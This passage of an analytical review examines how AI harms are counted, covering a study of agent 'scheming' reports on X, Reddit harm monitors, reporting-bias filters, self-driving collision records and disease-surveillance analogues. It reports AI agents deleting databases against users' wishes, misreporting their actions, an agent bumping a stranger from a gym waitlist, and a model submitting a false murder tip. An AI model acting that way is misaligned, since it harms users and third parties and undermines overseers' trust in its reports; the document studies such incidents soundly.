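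The comparison overstates how well Opus 4.6 performs, for two reasons. A consensus is easier to match than another person's scores, as in MIT's test of its tracker. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its performance.

A more serious problem is that real cases are rare. The 52 test posts included examples of each behaviour, but only about one in 205 of the posts that Opus 4.6 scored in the full run reached the threshold of 5. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 400, it would have accepted about 460 posts by mistake, about half of the 895 that reached the threshold. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. The researchers read high-scoring and unusual incidents themselves, but they don't report checking a random sample of the posts that scored 5, where mistakes are most likely. They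 also don't report testing how many real cases the first filter discarded.

### What the fivefold rise rules out

In the study's best-known result, incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Incidents grew faster than the filtered posts, so the rise wasn't just a result of people complaining about AI more. If incidents had grown at the same rate as those posts, there would have been about 112 in the last period instead of 319. Statistical tests show that the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also doesn't come from a change of scoring model, because Opus 4.6 scored the posts from all five months.

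The comparison can't rule out that incidents rose because people used agents more. An agent with access to a user's email account can delete the inbox, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do. Several companies released coding agents during the study, and OpenClaw, a free agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, appeared in November 2025. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could rise fivefold even if each task were no riskier than before. The study has no figures on how many tasks agents performed, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use, more capable models and changes in reporting are all possible explanations.

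Imitation could also have contributed. Merging the 112 posts about the deleted emails removes repeats of that story, but not posts by people who saw it and decided to share a similar failure of their own. The people posting may also have changed, since a new coding tool attracts software developers, who are more likely than other users to notice an unauthorised action and to have a log of it.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about programming became less frequent between 2023 and 2025, although the number of people using ChatGPT kept growing. The researchers suggest that users stopped posting about programming once it seemed routine, or moved to specialist forums. They describe posts as a record of what users consider "worth posting about". The count on X could similarly fall even if agents misbehaved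 more often, because users had come to expect misbehavior and no longer posted about it.

Some journalists ignored these possibilities. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October, treating a count of posts as a rate of misbehaviour. The same article quoted an expert who said that aggressive marketing would lead people to use AI for riskier tasks. Riskier use would raise the count even if the models did not change.

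### Is "scheming" the right word?

Other critics objected to the study's language. The summary of *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing* (Bordoloi, 2026) begins "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying" and blames the systems' creators. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly argues that coverage calling agents "rogue" after they escaped from tests unhelpfully treats software as human.

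The objection has some merit, because the word "scheming" implies a hidden goal that a screenshot can rarely establish. An agent may delete a folder because it misread the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this for their most damaging cases, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service. They also warn that a model's written reasoning, the main evidence in some incidents, may not reflect how it reached its answer. They instructed the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

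But deleting a database does harm whatever the agent's reasons. The 698 incidents are better evidence that agents do things their users forbade, and sometimes misreport what they did, than that agents have plans of their own.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI testing organisation METR that doesn't depend on social media, shows that the behaviour described on X isn't only a product of forged or misread screenshots. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the cases, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked only the most interesting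 cases from its own tests, and the public documents cover only what companies noticed and chose to disclose.

### What happened after March 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now publishes updates under the name Loss of Control Observatory. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the figures as 306 incidents in July, 158 in June and 1,664 so far in 2026.

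The near-doubling in July brought the rate to 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study. If the method stayed the same, the rate had fallen by about half by June and then returned to its earlier level, so comparing only June and July can give a misleading picture of the trend.

Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Most of the cases caused no significant harm, although the Observatory rated a growing share as more severe. In one case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia to give its user the place. A newspaper probably wouldn't run a story about this incident alone.

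News-based monitors record such cases poorly or not at all. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AIID. Atherton reports that the AIID added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026, while the Observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. The two use different definitions, so the gap doesn't show how many incidents the AIID should have included.

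AIM recorded press coverage of the counts instead of the individual cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records a study of nearly 700 cases as a single entry. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does the same for July's total and labels it one incident. The machine-written reason for that label mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the Observatory described most of its cases as causing no significant harm.

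### Monitoring complaints on Reddit

A much larger system covers Reddit. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues at Google and the University of Edinburgh collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI. The study defines harm loosely, including anxiety about AI, and the model tagged 45% of the selected posts as user frustration. The study doesn't group posts about the same incident, so its totals count complaints rather than incidents.

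The researchers report a precision of 70% and a recall of 97% for the filter, based on 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The scores imply that the model was right to accept 35 posts and wrong to reject one, so recall in the sample was 35 out of 36.

In the full collection, however, the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If it was wrong about 2% of some 5.1 million rejected posts, it missed about 100,000 while correctly finding about 400,000:

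recall = 400,000 ÷ (400,000 + 100,000) = 80%

One mistake is too few for a reliable estimate, so the true figure could be well above or below 80%. But the published 97% applies only to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts.

Rowe and colleagues provide some independent support for the trend on X. Reddit posts about agents taking unwanted actions, and about related security problems, rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of all harm posts. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to X caused the rise there. The researchers link the Reddit increase to the spread of OpenClaw and similar tools, so it doesn't show whether agents became more dangerous or just more common.

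Reddit posts also show harms that news stories about individual victims would rarely cover. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. The number of these posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently, and both peaks were visible within days.

Dai and colleagues tested how early such a signal can appear. Their monitor tracks how often different subjects come up and looks for statistically meaningful growth. When run on old data, it detected a rise in posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. The researchers already knew the problem had emerged, which makes detection easier. The monitor now runs on live data and updates daily, so its future warnings will be a fairer test.

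### Forgeries, jokes and posts by machines

Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat links to shared chats as more reliable than screenshots, which anyone can edit, because the linked page comes from the AI company and the user can't alter it. A genuine chat can still mislead if the user asked for a sinister answer earlier or set up the chat in a way the link doesn't show. Screenshots also capture agents working outside a chat window, where many of the study's incidents occurred, so a monitor that accepted only links would lose much of its best material.

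The study's main safeguard is its instructions for the scoring model. These exclude jokes, memes, advertising, role-play about conscious machines and cases in which the user provoked the behaviour. They also require the lower score when in doubt and a zero for any post without a transcript. The model didn't always follow these instructions, since the published examples include an incident supported by an email exchange rather than a transcript.

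These rules should filter out most jokes, but they are weak against competent forgeries because a forger would produce the kind of clear, detailed transcript that scores well on the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be fake and suggest contacting the people who posted them when the stakes are high. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects patients' reports of side effects from medicines and is useful even though some reports are unreliable.

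A post may be written by AI. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that software has more trouble recognising AI-written posts when they are short, when a larger model wrote them or when the model could read the conversation it was joining. Posts on X are often short, so a monitor can't be relied on to filter out the AI-written ones.

AI agents have also started posting without anyone intending it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a German message board, apparently to communicate with each other during a web-search task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts themselves were the incident, but a monitor designed to read user complaints could easily misinterpret them.

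### Privacy and access to the platforms

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reason that people who post these transcripts publicly want others to examine them. Their software removes usernames, display names and user IDs before anyone reads the posts, and they use only language models that don't keep the text for training. But the paper also prints the ID numbers of its example posts and links to the originals, so a reader can find out who posted them in seconds. The links let other researchers check the evidence, but they undo most of the protection that removing the names provided.

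Rowe and colleagues, by contrast, paraphrase their quotations and release only machine-written summaries, arguing that posting in public doesn't amount to consent to research. Readers can't trace a summary to its author by searching for the wording, but they also can't check it against the original post. In the researchers' own test of 100 summaries, 7 described a harm that wasn't in the post.

All of these monitors also depend on data from companies that have no obligation to provide it. The X study collected its posts through the platform's API, the interface through which software requests data. Dai and colleagues combined Reddit's API with an existing archive. Rowe and colleagues used a collection of Reddit pages held by an organisation that some of them are affiliated with, and left out all comments because the collection was incomplete. Outside researchers may not be able to get the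 same data.

If a platform raises its prices, restricts searches or loses users, the number of incidents found can fall without any change in how AI systems behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want to add Reddit and GitHub, a site where developers share code. Counting incidents separately for each platform would make this kind of drop easier to spot, because only the affected platform's count would suddenly fall.

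## Which harms reach public text and which do not

Monitors can find some harms on social media that newspapers don't cover, but only if someone notices the harm, blames an AI system for it and posts about it. Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from a harm to a database entry into six filters, and a case must pass all six to be recorded.

- Detection: somebody notices the harm.
- Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system contributed to it.
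- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the case fits the database's definition.

"Detection" here means that a person notices the harm. This happens long before a monitor's software classifies an article as describing a harm or not.

### How the filters multiply

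Like the recall of a monitor's own steps, the six pass rates multiply, if each refers only to the cases that passed the filters before it. Suppose that one kind of harm passes each filter 90% of the time and another passes each 50% of the time:

0.9⁶ = 0.53 and 0.5⁶ = 0.016

If each kind of harm occurs 1,000 times, the database will contain about 531 cases of the first and 16 of the second, a 34-fold difference even though the two are equally common.

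A better monitor can't remove most of the bias in this example, because it can improve only the last two filters. Even if it captured every report and never misjudged the scope, the totals would rise to 656 and 63, and the first harm would still look about ten times as common as the second.

One filter that blocks most harms can also matter more than all the others combined. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each of five filters and a 5% chance of passing the sixth has about a 3% chance of reaching the database. Raising the chance of passing each of the first five to 100% would increase this only to 5%.

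All these pass rates are invented. Estimating real ones requires a list of harms compiled without the press, such as official crash records.

### A viral reply and a quiet credit model

Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases at opposite ends of the range. In one, an American chatbot gives a shocking reply that spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes. The table follows both through the filters, with some details added for illustration:

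| Filter | Chatbot reply | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user reads it at once | Each applicant sees only one refusal |
| Attribution | A chatbot obviously wrote it | The bank may not mention a model |
| Recording | A screenshot takes seconds | The pattern is visible only across thousands of decisions in the bank's files |
| Disclosure | The user posts it and the company responds | The bank has no reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to sue |
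| Capture | News sites cover it as an AI story | There is no article to collect |
| Scope | Doubtful, if the reply harmed nobody | Probably fits, as a violation of rights |

The credit model fits the OECD's definition better than the chatbot's reply does, but no editor or software gets to apply the definition to it. In Mengesha and colleagues' example, the bank eventually replaces the model and nobody identifies the pattern.

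Public text captures many harms only partially. Some cases of algorithmic bias become public through lawsuits, and academic surveys uncover other harms that the press missed. Governments may keep terrorism-related incidents quiet for national security reasons. Deliberate attacks are especially hard to count because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attempts usually go unreported.

### Sudden events and slow harms

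The 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* show which kinds of harm reach public text. The researchers coded each incident for a single main harm to the individual child. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. The codebook also included desensitisation, but no incident received that code.

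Giving each incident only one code exaggerates this contrast, since a child could suffer two harms and only one would be counted. The researchers also warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependence on chatbots. A fake nude image has a date and a victim, and often leads to a school or police investigation, while dependence builds up in private over months.

Drama and novelty also affect which workers appear in the record. In August 2024, Ledford searched AIM for US incidents since January 2023 that affected workers and found 600. From all 721 incidents then in the AIID, Ledford identified only 57 as labour-related. This doesn't mean that the AIID had missed nine-tenths of the harm to workers, because the two numbers measure different things:

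| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-related incidents | 600 | 57 |
| Place and period | United States, 19 months | All countries and years in the database |
| How they were chosen | AIM's automatic "workers" label | Keyword search, then reading by hand |
| Threats that had not happened yet | 35% of entries | Excluded |

Removing the future threats would leave about 390 AIM entries. Some of those are about the people who build AI systems, whom AIM's label also covers. Ledford excluded staffing disputes and leadership changes at AI companies from the AIID set, along with most deepfakes.

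AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where they involved copyright, personal data and the use of people's likenesses. Ledford suspects that AIM over-represents entertainment because the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage. This is plausible, but the study has no figures on how many workers AI actually affected in each industry.

Harms to workers can also be hard to find even when the press covers them. Ledford searched the AIID's articles for seven terms, including "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". Fewer than a third of the 533 articles attached to the 57 labour incidents matched any of them. Reporters had often framed the story around something else, with labour in the background.

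### Victims who can't speak for themselves

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined who first revealed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. Victims and the general public, counted as one group, revealed the most. Journalists, authorities and researchers revealed others, but the companies that developed or used the systems rarely did.

This finding describes only incidents that became public. If victims are the main source, harms are likely to stay hidden when their victims don't know about them or can't complain. By its own account, the study under-represents problems known only inside companies and government bodies. It found just one case of biased or false material in a training dataset, but outsiders can seldom inspect such data, so the true number could be far higher.

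Children who are harmed depend on others to report what happened. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account. Each became public through someone else, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. In 112 cases, the available reports didn't contain enough information to classify the harm to the individual child.

The victim of an AI harm may never have used the system. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had no account with the app and no record of what it had done, so they depended on someone noticing the images as they circulated. A monitor that relied on user complaints would probably miss a case like this.

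### Language, region and size

Mengesha and colleagues list English-language bias among the weaknesses of news-based databases but don't measure it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* relies mostly on English-language sources and didn't record the country of each incident, so it can't show how the harms were distributed across countries.

Totals by country are hard to interpret. Three countries account for 60% of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, but they may also use more AI than other countries. The Croatian deepfakes that Atherton added to the AIID in 2026 are stronger evidence. Fact-checkers or journalists had already written about them, so they had passed the first four filters and failed at capture. But a search of a few countries' media can't show how often this happens. To measure it, researchers could take random samples of AI harms reported in Croatian and in English,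 then check what share of each a monitor had recorded.

The evidence on company size has a similar weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that media-based databases over-represent large AI companies, but large companies also have more users and should cause more incidents even if their products are no more dangerous. A fair comparison would need incidents per user. Still, a company's fame probably helps a case through several filters. For example, most people know that ChatGPT is AI, while a rejected tenant may never learn which firm's software scored the application.

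When Ledford collected the data, AIM took each entry's headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic. An entry could therefore be based on a large outlet's brief account even when a local paper had investigated the incident in detail.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 case shows how much can depend on disclosure. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicides. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

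Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The public learned of it around 9 October, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The tip had been in the website's records since July, but nobody was looking for it. Even someone who read it would have had little reason to suspect an AI model rather than a prankster. In practice, only Anthropic could recognise what had happened and report it.

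Anthropic's disclosure also omitted the names of the organisations in its examples and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their case, but at least one other government website remained unidentified. An editor would struggle to match an anonymous case with later coverage or to check whether the database already had it.

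A company that investigates its models and publishes the results can look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic supplied most of the public documents behind METR's catalogue of AI agent incidents, which may reflect its openness more than its models' behaviour. If disclosure makes a company look worse in a database, companies have a reason to publish less.

Scope would also be an obstacle in this case. Under the OECD's definition, a tip that never reached investigators is probably a hazard at most. The AIID might accept it as a near miss, because something outside the model stopped the tip from going further.

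### When the bias itself changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons between two periods are more robust than raw totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If 2% of harms reach the database in both periods, twice as many harms will produce twice as many entries. But if the share rises from 2% to 4%, entries will double even with no increase in harms.

Journalists' attention to particular harms changes over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, three students, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), used embeddings to group the AIID's reports by subject. Robot accidents were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018, but coverage of them then fell sharply, while reports on self-driving cars kept increasing. The students interpret this as a shift in journalists' focus. They had no separate count of robot accidents, so they couldn't rule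 out a real decline, though warehouse injuries certainly become less novel as they recur.

A famous product or case can bring more harms into public text. Reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the increase extended to deepfakes and image generators. Some of the increase must reflect real growth in harm, since many more people were using these tools. But fame also makes it easier to attribute harm to AI. After newspapers report that a teenager died following months of conversations with a chatbot, another family may check a relative's chat history for the first time. The harm they find may be years old, but it appears in the record as part of a new wave.

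Changes in how a database collects reports can look like changes in how often harm occurs. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection, not to a decline in incidents. Someone using the annual totals to measure harm would have concluded that AI became safer that year. The low 2022 total also makes the next year's increase look steeper. Editors can later fill such gaps by adding old cases, so the apparent trend may depend on when a researcher downloads the data.

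### What a biased record can still establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Other schools can learn from this case that a person should check an alert before police respond, even if they don't know the system's error rate. Child-safety researchers also found cases that didn't fit well into taxonomies designed for adults, so they added categories such as compulsive use and over-reliance.

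Mengesha and colleagues have a stronger case for treating recorded harm as a lower bound, because actual harm can't be less than what has already been recorded. They expect even a database with duplicates to undercount most kinds of harm.

Whether it does depends on two numbers:

entries ÷ actual harms = share of harms recorded × entries per recorded harm

The number of entries is a lower bound only if this product is no greater than 1. AIM's 77 US entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 came down to three individual cases after cleaning, so 77 is a valid lower bound on individual cases only if AIM recorded no more than about 4% of such cases. That may be true, but we can't tell from the entries. Three is a much safer minimum.

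A monitor's count is most likely to fail as a lower bound for harms that nearly always make the news. If a monitor records 90% of fatal robotaxi crashes and creates an average of 1.5 entries for each one it records, its total will be 35% too high. For a harm that rarely becomes public, the same rate of duplication would still leave the total below the true number.

Even without duplicates, a count of reported harms may not be a valid minimum if it includes unproven allegations or estimates. The AIID's minimum of 10,014 chatbot harms for 2025, for example, is mostly a language model's estimate, not a count of documented cases. A minimum for actual harm should also exclude hazards and near misses.

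Even a valid lower bound may be too low to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. Most of these conversations would never lead to an event that a reporter could cover. The researchers recommend surveys and company data for harms this private or widespread, and acknowledge that the lower bound from recorded cases currently has little effect on their estimates.

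Lower bounds can't be used to rank harms, either. If one harm occurred at least 531 times and another at least 16 times, the second may still be more common. The credit model that nobody reported has a lower bound of zero, whether it wrongly refused loans to ten people or 100,000.

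## Testing news-based counts against independent records

To check whether a news-based count reflects actual harms, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on the press. Few kinds of AI harm have one, but collisions involving self-driving cars in California do. Companies that test such cars on the state's public roads must report a collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days if it injures someone or damages property, and they face penalties if they don't. The DMV's record therefore includes minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that reporters wouldn't cover.

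### Self-driving collisions in California

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the DMV's record with the AIID. It used 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports attached. In the months that both records cover, the AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

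The different totals wouldn't matter much if the two series rose and fell together, but they were only weakly correlated. The researchers calculated a correlation coefficient of 0.123, where 1 means two series always move in proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the coefficient shows that one series accounts for only 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other.

Late news coverage could weaken the correlation, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The correlation was highest when the AIID lagged the DMV by two months, but it was still only 0.199. No shift gave a statistically significant result, so delay alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

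Abraham and colleagues report results for 85 months, but their dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The estimate is rough even with 85 months of data, because a measured correlation of 0.123 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.33.

### Sorting the months into phases

Health agencies often describe an epidemic by its phase, such as growth or decline, when they can't count cases precisely. Abraham and colleagues tried the same approach with AI incidents. They defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Software assigned each month a phase based on how far the count was from its average and whether it had been rising over three months.

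The software did this separately for the AIID and the DMV. The two phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85, compared with 9.7% expected by chance:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is barely better than chance, but a high score was impossible. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the software labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence", a phase it never gave to the DMV series. The two series could therefore agree in at most 39 months, which would have made kappa about 0.40. They agreed in 13 of those 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

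The phases also don't suit such small numbers. The AIID averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a month with a single incident was above average, and the software never assigned either of the two "rare" phases. Over the full 128 months of AIID data, moving one threshold slightly switched 26 months between "endemic and mitigated" and "endemic and unmitigated". A regulator would presumably respond very differently to those two labels.

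### Turning points

The researchers also used software to find the months in which the average level of each series changed. In the DMV data it found five: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the AIID data it found three: February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024. Only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both.

Even those two matches may be due to chance. All the dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. If so, there were only 14 possible dates, and random sets of three and five of them would share at least two dates about 27% of the time.

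One turning point missing from the AIID data has a clear cause. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then one of Waymo's main competitors, reportedly hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AIID's self-driving count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to increased media coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the count still didn't show that a large source of collisions had gone.

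Abraham and colleagues tested 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and found no significant effect of any of them in the AIID data. They expected eight of the events to reduce incidents, but incidents increased after four of those.

### What the weak correlation doesn't prove

Sparse data would weaken the correlation even if the AIID were a perfectly fair sample of collisions. Suppose the DMV records an average of 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each collision has an 8% chance of entering the AIID, however serious it is. The AIID would then record 0.8 incidents a month, about the same as its actual average between December 2020 and November 2024. If p is the chance of entering the AIID, M the average number of collisions and V their variance, the expected correlation is:

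r = √(pV ÷ (pV + (1 − p)M)) = √(2 ÷ (2 + 9.2)) = 0.42

An unbiased database of this size would therefore have a correlation of only 0.42. The standard deviation is assumed, but the example shows that sparse data would rule out a correlation near 1 even without bias. The measured correlation of 0.123 is lower still, so sparse data probably isn't the whole explanation.

Much of the rest may come from differences in what the two records cover. The AIID includes incidents outside California and incidents involving driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The 75 incidents also include two that don't belong in a record of self-driving collisions, one in which the navigation app Waze was involved in directing drivers during a wildfire and one about Tesla's allegedly misleading marketing.

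The DMV's record also has limits. In 2024, the state's rule (*Reporting Collisions*, California Code of Regulations) applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, so it would not cover a collision during a commercial service that no longer needed one. Abraham and colleagues reasonably treat the DMV data as the closest available thing to the truth, but the number of reports could fall because a company had moved from testing to commercial service.

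The most important difference is severity. The DMV counts a scratched door and a death as one collision each, while reporters mostly write about crashes that are serious or strange. The AIID could include every life-threatening crash in California and its monthly counts could still have a correlation near zero with the DMV's, because such crashes would be a tiny share of the 793 collisions in the DMV's data. The comparison shows that monthly AIID counts are a poor guide to the number of collisions, but it doesn't show that the database misses serious harm.

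Matching individual records would answer that question. A researcher could take 50 DMV reports of collisions that injured someone and look for each one in the AIID. This would estimate the share recorded to within about 14 percentage points, and a second sample of collisions without injuries would show how much severity affects whether a collision is recorded. Abraham and colleagues don't report such a match. The severity labels they used for the AIID wouldn't help, because they came from a field about national security impact, not physical injury. None of the 75 incidents is labeled "severe", although they include deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018.

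### Can experts do better with the same reports?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from the AIID than software can. To show this, they read the reports themselves. They left out Teslas, because a human supervises those cars, and found that the few incidents outside California came from small tests. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. This let them look in the incident counts for signs that a service had started, grown or closed.

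They identified three main changes. In February 2016, a Google self-driving car and a bus collided, marking the arrival of the risk in California. In June 2022, a Cruise car was in a collision that injured several people in San Francisco, a sign that a second company was expanding there. In October 2023, the pedestrian accident led Cruise to withdraw.

The researchers conclude that this reading found two of the most important turning points in the DMV data. The dates match only loosely, since June 2022 and October 2023 are six and two months after the nearest DMV turning points. The two-month gap may be due to the software's five-month steps, because an analysis of Cruise's collisions alone found a change around the time of the suspension. The 2016 collision happened before the comparison period. The reading found nothing to match the changes in April 2020, February 2021 or November 2024.

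Hindsight is a bigger problem, because the readers were the paper's authors, who knew what had happened to Cruise and had already analysed the DMV data. They say they deliberately used only the AIID for this exercise, but they couldn't forget what they already knew. In a fairer test, outside experts would receive only the reports available up to a certain month, say whether anything important had changed, and then compare their answers with DMV data they hadn't seen. Even this test might be too easy for self-driving cars, because anyone who followed the industry in 2023 knew about Cruise.

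The assumption about safety also limits what experts can find. If a software update made cars more dangerous per mile, a reader who assumed this was rare would probably attribute the extra incidents to more driving. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in risk. For harms such as deepfakes, experts have no official record they could use to correct a mistaken reading.

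### Disease outbreaks in the news

Health agencies have used software to search the news for disease outbreaks since the 1990s, so they have had longer to test it. One of the oldest systems is Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN). According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) verified between July 1998 and August 2001. It also detected an unusual respiratory illness in China's Guangdong province in November 2002, months before the WHO declared the SARS outbreak.

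Those results show that the system was useful, but the 56% doesn't measure recall, because the WHO first learned about many of the outbreaks from GPHIN and its list couldn't include an outbreak that nobody noticed.

Laboratory tests provide a more independent comparison. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) studied seasonal flu in 24 countries between 2013 and 2019. They looked for sudden changes in the number of laboratory-confirmed cases and in weekly counts of flu reports from two systems, HealthMap and the WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). HealthMap gathers news and expert reports, while EIOS combines several systems, including HealthMap.

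The news counts eventually showed 175 of the 238 outbreaks (74%), but only 22 of the 238 (9%) within two weeks of their start. HealthMap detected no outbreaks that quickly in half of the 24 countries, and EIOS detected none that quickly in 19. False alarms also varied widely by country, with HealthMap's precision above 75% in nine countries and below 50% in four. In the United States, EIOS showed several apparent epidemics outside the 2018 flu season.

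Ganser and colleagues removed 9,012 of HealthMap's 31,796 reports (28%) as duplicates because they had the same identification number as another report. Articles from different outlets about one outbreak would normally have different numbers, so many of the remaining reports probably still covered the same events.

Seasonal flu is a hard test for these systems because its arrival is expected and therefore isn't news. They do better with rare diseases. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (2013) tested seven systems on fewer than 30 outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in people and animals. Each system found between 38% and 72% of the outbreaks, and together they found 93%, on average 10 days before the official report. Only two outbreaks were found by all seven systems. Precision was low, ranging from 3% to 24% across the systems.

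News articles can be used to raise an alert or to count cases. One article about sick poultry is enough to make an official investigate, and a false alarm wastes only a little time. A count is reliable only if the number of articles rises and falls with the number of cases, and whether it does depends on how interested reporters are. A system that monitors AI harms may likewise be good at finding the first case of a new kind of harm but bad at showing whether that harm is increasing.

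Health officials can usually confirm an outbreak by testing patients. At Germany's public health institute, an officer checks each possible threat against official sources, and colleagues then discuss it before it goes into a report. No laboratory test can confirm that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, so an AI monitor's false alarms can stay in its data for years.

### Protests counted by machine

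Political scientists face a similar problem when they count protests and armed conflicts. Two large automated databases of these events are the Global Data on Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) and the International Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) compared the databases' protest counts for Latin America with a record that people compiled by reading local and international news. The average correlation with the human record was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. The correlation between the two databases was only slightly higher, at 0.317. The human record also came from the news, so this comparison measures the software's mistakes, not the protests that reporters missed.

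False alarms were a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues took GDELT's protest records, kept those with working links, and removed duplicates and articles that seemed unlikely to be about a current protest. Only 49.5% of the remaining records described a real protest. Overall, 21% of the working links led to a real protest event. About 80% of ICEWS's filtered records described protests, though up to a fifth of its records were duplicates.

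Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, found a similar error rate in Europe. They read the articles behind 1,000 random GDELT protest events from six countries and could confirm only 448. Some of the others had nothing to do with protest, and some had the wrong location. GDELT recorded many Hong Kong protests as happening in the United Kingdom, much as AIM did with a breach of Canadian government data.

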